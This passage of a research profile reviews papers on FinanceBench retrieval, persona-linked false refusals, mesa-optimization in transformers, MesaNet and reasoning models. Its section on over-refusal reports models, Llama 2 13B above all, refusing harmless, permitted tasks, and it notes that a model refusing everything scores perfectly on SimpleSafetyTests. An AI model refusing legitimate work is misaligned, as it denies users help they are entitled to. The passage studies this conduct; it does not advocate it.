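The FinanceBench abstract highlights a single result, that GPT-4-Turbo with a retrieval system "incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81% of questions". In most of those cases, the model replied that it lacked the information. Llama 2 also answered 19% correctly, but nearly all its failures were wrong answers, which, as Islam and colleagues note, are worse for an analyst because they can go unnoticed. They also argue that this retrieval setup, with one store shared by all the filings, is closest to what businesses use, because long prompts are slow and expensive and some filings do not fit. That was a reasonable case in 2023, but it also means that the abstract features the lowest score outside the closed-book test.

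The order of the prompt also affected accuracy. When the question came before the filing instead of after it, GPT-4-Turbo's long-context score fell from 79% to 25% and Claude 2's from 76% to 37%. The researchers suspect that the models lost track of the question after thousands of tokens of financial text. Scherrer had seen a milder sensitivity to the prompt in the moral survey, where some models changed their answers when the question was reworded.

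Template questions make up 78% of FinanceBench but only a third of the sample, and models with retrieval typically did worst on them. The shared-store scores would therefore probably have been even lower on all 10,231 questions.

By 2026 the retrieval problem was largely solved, at least on the public questions. In *AgenticRAG*, a Microsoft paper, Suresh, Mak and colleagues (2026) let the model search for documents, look for keywords inside them, open the relevant pages and repeat as needed. GPT-5-mini answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly this way, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same. With the evidence pages supplied, GPT-5-mini reached 94%. Traditional one-shot retrieval scored only 24% in their tests, not far above the 19% of 2023 (though they used 84 documents, not 360). So most of the gain came from letting the model search repeatedly. This used about 115,000 tokens per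 question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. The last few points may be out of reach for any model, since Islam and colleagues concede that some reference answers are open to dispute.

Finding the right page still matters in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), which tests twenty models on a different set of questions about company reports. Their average accuracy drops from 77.9% to 12.0% when the retriever fails to find enough context.

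Researchers still use FinanceBench, but harder tests have replaced it for evaluating the most advanced models. *FinVerify* (2026) uses 67 FinanceBench questions to test programs that check financial answers. The *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) has 537 questions written by experts, who were told to make them depend on several documents. *FinTradeBench* (2026) reported a top score of 61% on Vals Finance Agent v2, another of the harder tests.

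The 81% figure is still cited, although the models behind it have been superseded. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) and Patronus AI's page on *FinanceBench* both repeat it. On the same page, the company offers the full dataset for licence and invites enquiries about custom finance work. Only the 150 sample questions are free, for noncommercial use. Outsiders can rerun those, as Suresh and colleagues did.

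### The opposite error

A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on SimpleSafetyTests. Vidgen and colleagues warn that their safety instruction might also make models refuse more harmless requests, which their test cannot detect. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), including Vidgen, had already built a test for that error, *XSTest*. It has 250 safe prompts, including some that only sound dangerous, such as a programmer asking how to "kill" a process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. HELM Safety includes both tests, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks that test as saturated too.

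*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) examines whether false refusals depend on the kind of person a prompt mentions. Scherrer, the third of six authors, was at Google by then but is listed as an independent researcher. The study uses 15 personas, each with one attribute of gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Muslim person". The three tasks are deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how polite a text is, and rating how offensive it is. All are legitimate, so every refusal counts as false.

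The researchers tested 16 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and wrote nine versions of each prompt. Some versions allowed the model to answer freely, some allowed only a label, and some also required it to pick one. With 15 personas, this made 135 combinations for every text, so they drew ten at random for each text. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

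Averaging the published rates over the other factors gives these ranges:

| Factor | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0% (Qwen2.5 32B) | 45% (Llama 2 13B) |
| Task | 1.4% (sentence inference) | 14.7% (offensiveness) |
| Persona | 4.2% (able-bodied person) | 14.7% (Black person) |

A formal sensitivity analysis, which measures how far the refusal rate shifts on average once one factor is known, ranks the factors in the same order, from most to least influential: model, task, persona and prompt wording.

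The two Llama 2 models, released in 2023, produced 70% of all refusals in the offensiveness task. Without them, the average refusal rate falls from 14.7% to about 5%. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of these harmless prompts. It also gave no unsafe answers on SimpleSafetyTests, probably partly because it tended to refuse prompts in general. Meta's later models mostly stopped refusing the harmless prompts, and Llama 3.2 3B refused only 0.1%. Among Google's models, the rate rose from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for Gemma 2 9B.

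Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated the effect of personas. Their ranking only partly supports this. Every prompt used for it mentions a persona, so it reflects how much the choice of persona matters but not the effect of mentioning one at all. The researchers measured that effect separately for the offensiveness task, and it was large for some models. Qwen1.5 32B never refused without a persona but refused 17% of the time with one. The refusal rate rose from almost zero to 13% for Gemma 2 9B, and from 9% to 23% for Llama 3 8B.

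Wording also matters more than its last-place ranking suggests. Qwen1.5 32B refused 52% of the offensiveness prompts that let it answer freely, and Gemma 2 9B refused 40%. These make up about a third of the prompts but account for nearly all of the two models' refusals. When asked for only a label, the models almost never refused.

The gaps between personas are harder to interpret. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues treat them as a sign that some groups get worse service. But the inference prompts, for example, ask how a person from a given group would label the text, so a model that declines may be avoiding a guess about what Black or Muslim people think, rather than refusing to help a Black or Muslim user. Measuring that kind of refusal would require prompts from users who mention their own identity. The study also covers no commercial models and no models above 32 billion parameters, and its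 newest models date from 2024.

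## Research at Google in Zurich

Scherrer seems to have moved from Patronus AI to Google between the April 2024 CV and the June 2024 update of Scherrer's home page, though the home page gives no start date. As of July 2026, Google Research still had a profile page for Scherrer. Scherrer is on Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, and frequent co-authors include Johannes von Oswald and João Sacramento.

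### A learning algorithm inside the network

An LLM can often do a new task correctly when its prompt includes a few worked examples, even though its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation for it. Scherrer is a co-author but not a lead author. The preprint came out in September 2023, before Scherrer joined Patronus AI or Google.

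They studied transformers, the type of network behind most LLMs. They hypothesize that training a transformer to predict the next item in a sequence can produce a second, smaller learning algorithm inside it, which runs each time the network reads an input. They call this mesa-optimization, a term from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on the risk of a learned optimizer pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. In these experiments the internal goal is only to predict the sequence well, so the results bear on whether such optimizers can arise, not whether they would be dangerous.

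The simplest training sequences are lists of vectors in which each item is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix, plus some noise. Every sequence has a new matrix, so memorizing one is no use and the network has to infer it from the items so far. The standard method is least squares, which looks for the matrix $\Phi$ that minimizes

$$L_t(\Phi)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1}-\Phi s_{t'}\rVert^2$$

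where $s_t$ is item *t*. With single numbers instead of vectors, suppose the sequence so far is 4, 2, 1. The best multiplier is 0.5, so the prediction for the next item is 0.5. Gradient descent gets there gradually. Starting from a multiplier of 0 with a step size of 0.04, it reaches 0.4, then 0.48, then 0.496.

A transformer can do the same arithmetic with attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. Each token produces a key, a value and a query. In linear attention, a simplified form, the layer multiplies each earlier value by the product of its key and the current query, then adds the results. Here the keys are the earlier inputs (4 and 2), the values are the items that followed them (2 and 1), and the query is the current item (1). The sum is 2×4×1 + 1×2×1 = 10, and scaling it by 0.04 gives 0.4, the prediction after one gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues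 proved that one linear attention layer can perform exactly one such step if each token already contains the previous item as well as its own.

They then looked for this algorithm in trained networks:

- **Copying:** after the first layer of a full transformer, a simple linear readout could recover the previous item from the current token almost perfectly.
- **One linear layer:** the trained layer carried out one step of gradient descent almost exactly.
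- **Several linear layers:** 16 numbers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head (one of the parallel units in a layer) with almost no loss of accuracy.
- **Full transformers:** networks with three and seven attention layers improved with longer sequences in nearly the same way as three and seven steps of a faster version of gradient descent. The researchers had tuned that algorithm for its own accuracy, not to imitate the networks.

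The evidence is strongest for the single layer, where the parameters match the theory. It is less direct for deeper networks, because different algorithms can produce similar error curves and a network may not use the information that a readout can recover from it. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that they could not connect the compressed deep networks exactly to their theory.

Another possible explanation of in-context learning is that the network finds the most similar earlier item and predicts whatever followed it. That method becomes much less accurate as the vectors get longer, while least squares barely changes. From the second layer on, the trained networks also behaved almost linearly when the vectors were long, which fits least squares better than a search for the closest match.

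The theory also suggests one reason why LLMs' errors sometimes rise over the first few examples before they fall. The trained transformers had learned to pair every item with the next, so when they received a list of questions and answers, they also paired each answer with the unrelated question after it. All of these results come from synthetic sequences, though, and the paper does not establish that LLMs process text the same way.

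### MesaNet

If many attention layers together approximate least squares, a network with a layer that solves the problem directly should need fewer layers. The 2023 paper introduced such a layer, called the mesa layer. On the synthetic tasks, a network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa layer outperformed seven-layer transformers. But the mesa layer had to process tokens one at a time, which made training slow. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues redesigned it in *MesaNet* (2025), which lists von Oswald and Scherrer as equal contributors. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, another major machine learning conference.

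The practical motive is the cost of long texts. A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so the memory and computation needed for each new token grow with the length of the text. A recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size instead. In many recent designs the summary is a matrix that maps keys to values, and the designs differ in how they update it. Gated linear attention adds each new pair to the matrix and lets old ones fade. DeltaNet takes one gradient step to reduce the error on the newest pair. The mesa layer finds the matrix that best fits all the pairs so far:

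$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\zeta_{tt'}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi\Lambda\Phi^\top)$$

Here *k* and *v* are keys and values, $\zeta_{tt'}$ gives less weight to older pairs, and the term with $\Lambda$ stops the entries of the matrix from growing too large. For a query $q_t$, the layer's output is

$$\hat\Phi_t q_t=G_t(H_t+\Lambda)^{-1}q_t$$

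where $G_t$ is a running weighted sum of $vk^\top$ and $H_t$ is a running weighted sum of $kk^\top$. Both have a fixed size, so the layer never needs to look at the earlier tokens again. In the example of 4, 2, 1, *G* is 2×4 + 1×2 = 10 and *H* is 4² + 2² = 20. Without forgetting or $\Lambda$, the answer is 10/20 = 0.5 straight away.

In a real layer, *H* is a matrix, and the layer has to solve a system of linear equations for every token in every head. The 2023 version updated the inverse matrix from token to token, which became numerically unstable when the layer also had to forget old information. MesaNet uses the conjugate gradient method, which starts from a guess and improves it in steps, choosing each direction so that it does not undo earlier progress. The main work in each step is multiplying *H* by a vector. This has the same form as linear attention, so existing fast methods for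 linear attention can process many tokens in parallel.

The researchers trained models with 140 million, 440 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens of text. The rival models had the same surrounding architecture and saw the same data in the same order, and each had its own tuned learning rate. These are some of the results at 1 billion parameters, in percent:

| Model | Global reasoning | Local reasoning | Recall from the text | Word scrambling |
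|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba2 | 41.6 | 50.5 | 37.7 | 4.2 |
| DeltaNet | 43.9 | 51.6 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 44.8 | 50.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 45.0 | 50.5 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer, last 1,024 tokens only | 45.7 | 51.4 | 40.8 | 6.7 |
| Transformer | 45.5 | 51.6 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet beat the other recurrent models on most measures, but often by a small margin. Its perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) was 10.83 on held-out text, compared with 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet. It trailed the full transformer by much more, over 10 points, on recall tests, which require a model to retrieve information from earlier in the text. A recurrent model keeps only a fixed-size summary of that text, which is likely to lose some of the information.

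MesaNet matched the transformer's perplexity when averaged over six text collections, but the two models differed in where their errors fell. Recurrent models tend to predict better than transformers near the start of a text and worse later on. MesaNet kept its lead for more than 512 tokens, but it is weaker in long texts, where a recurrent model saves the most computation.

One of the restricted transformers, which could see only four tokens at a time, scored 49.6% on the "local" reasoning tests, two points below the full transformer. Researchers often use these tests to compare architectures, but they are evidently a poor measure of how well a model uses context.

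The mesa layer's accuracy requires extra computation at inference, when the trained model is in use. With *n* solver steps, it needs roughly *n* times as much arithmetic as linear attention, and the main experiments used 30 steps. If each calculation stops once its error is small enough, the average falls to about nine steps with no loss of quality. In most layers, only one or two heads need more steps as the text gets longer. On an H100, a common AI chip, MesaNet still generated text about as fast as other recurrent models, because moving data took more time than the arithmetic. Even so, von Oswald and colleagues call the extra computation the design's biggest shortcoming. The largest model they tested is small by current LLM standards, so it is unclear whether the advantage would hold in larger models.

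Other papers from this period deal with learning and architecture. *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (ICLR 2025) introduces a training method that led self-interested agents to cooperate by accounting for how the other agents learn. According to the abstract on Mila's page, *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* describes a controller that acts on a model's internal activations instead of choosing one token at a time, and that succeeds on some tasks with rare rewards where standard training fails. Scherrer worked with Stefan Bauer again on *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), which studies models that gain layers during training.

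### Societies of thought

Scherrer returned to the behaviour of LLMs in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026), which studies models that write out long working before they answer. The paper argues that these models do better partly because their working resembles a discussion between people with different personalities and expertise. According to its contribution statement, Junsol Kim, James Evans and Scherrer designed the study, and Kim and Shiyang Lai did the analysis. The paper was also on the programme of ICML 2026.

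The researchers gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary LLMs. Another LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read their reasoning and counted four conversational behaviours: asking a question and answering it, switching to another approach, disagreeing with an earlier step, and reconciling conflicting views. Its counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's (coefficients from 0.63 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

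The reasoning models showed far more of this behaviour, even after the researchers controlled for the problem and the length of the reasoning. The blog post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* notes that the researchers had to tell the ordinary models to reason aloud, since these models don't produce separate reasoning by default.

It is unclear how much of the reasoning models' advantage comes from this behaviour. The January 2026 preprint attributes more than 20% of it to social behaviour, directly or through habits such as checking, while the abstract on Google Research's page gives a figure of over 60%. Both estimates come from a statistical model of correlations, so the experiments are better evidence.

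The first experiment used the Countdown game, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many features, to a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise or realization, such as "Oh!", and strengthened or weakened it while the model worked on 1,024 puzzles. Accuracy was 27.1% without intervention, 54.8% with the feature strengthened and 23.8% with it weakened. Strengthening the feature also produced more conversational behaviour and about six more checks of the result per answer.

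This shows that the feature affects performance, but it is weaker evidence that conversation does. The researchers also strengthened 300 randomly chosen conversational features and 300 non-conversational ones. The conversational group did better by only about 4 percentage points, compared with a 28-point gain from the surprise feature. Most of that gain may therefore come from something specific to surprise, such as a prompt to look again at the last step.

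In a second set of experiments, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and the right format but not conversation. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common. Switches of approach increased at first but declined after about step 160, while reconciliation hardly increased.

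They also tested whether training models on dialogues before the reinforcement learning helps. They trained some models on solutions written as dialogues between two to four characters, and others on solutions to the same problems written in a single voice. All the solutions ended in the correct answer.

| Model and training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after single-voice solutions |
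|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The two Qwen versions eventually reached the same level, so the dialogues sped up that model's learning without improving its final performance. The dialogues also differ from the single-voice solutions in more than the number of speakers. In the paper's sample dialogue, the characters try something that fails and then correct it, while the sample single-voice solution goes directly to the right answer. The models may have benefited from seeing mistakes and corrections, regardless of the number of speakers. Testing single-voice solutions with the same false starts would help separate the two explanations.

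The evidence that the working contains several distinct perspectives is weaker still. Gemini divided each piece of working among imagined speakers and filled in a short personality questionnaire for each speaker. It found five speakers in the working for one chemistry problem. To check this method, the researchers removed the speaker labels from 1,196 human debates and had Gemini estimate the number of speakers. Its estimates correlated well with the true numbers (0.86). But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check does not show how often Gemini would mistake one person who keeps changing their mind for several speakers.

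Strengthening the surprise feature also activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. However, nearly half of all features (15,436 of 32,768) are related to expertise under the researchers' classification, so activating more of them could just mean that the text covers more topics.

In the experiments, changing the dialogue-like behaviour can change accuracy, which suggests that the behaviour has a function. The experiments do not show that a model simulates separate characters who persist through a problem. A single process that often expresses doubt and tries another approach could produce much the same text. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion within a simulated group or one mind's simulation of one.

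*DialogueReason* (2025), a paper by other researchers, instead describes the reasoning of these models as mainly a monologue that often reuses fixed strategies or shifts attention needlessly, and proposes training models to reason in explicit dialogue. The two descriptions are compatible if reasoning models are more conversational than ordinary LLMs but less so than real dialogue.

Kim and colleagues also suggest that teams of AI agents could benefit from diverse perspectives. However, *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites evidence that groups of agents can develop shared biases and that dense communication can make them agree too early.

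### When more data helps

In October 2025 Tanya Rodchenko, Natasha Noy and Scherrer published an opinion article, *Not Every AI Problem Is a Data Problem*, in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. They argue that more data and computing power will not solve every problem in AI, and that developers lack a clear way to tell in advance where they will help. According to the abstract on Google Research's page, the article proposes asking about five things:

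1. how well historical data predict the future
2. whether the patterns in the data are stable
3. whether it is clear what data the task requires
4. whether collecting high-quality data is feasible
5. how easy it is to assess the quality of the data

They contrast robotics, where scaling has sped up progress, with identifying misinformation, where they had yet to see a significant effect. The questions suggest some possible reasons for the difference. New false claims often concern new events, so old examples may be a poor guide, whereas the physics of gripping a cup stays the same. Judging whether a claim is true can also take a fact-checker a long time.

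The article also draws on topological data analysis, which studies the shape of a dataset. It suggests that structure which remains visible at several scales may be a sign that more data will help. The article presents these as early observations and calls for more research. The questions are a sensible checklist to use before collecting expensive data, but applying them to fields where the outcome is already known is a weak test. A stronger test would be to predict which fields will benefit from more data and then see whether they do.
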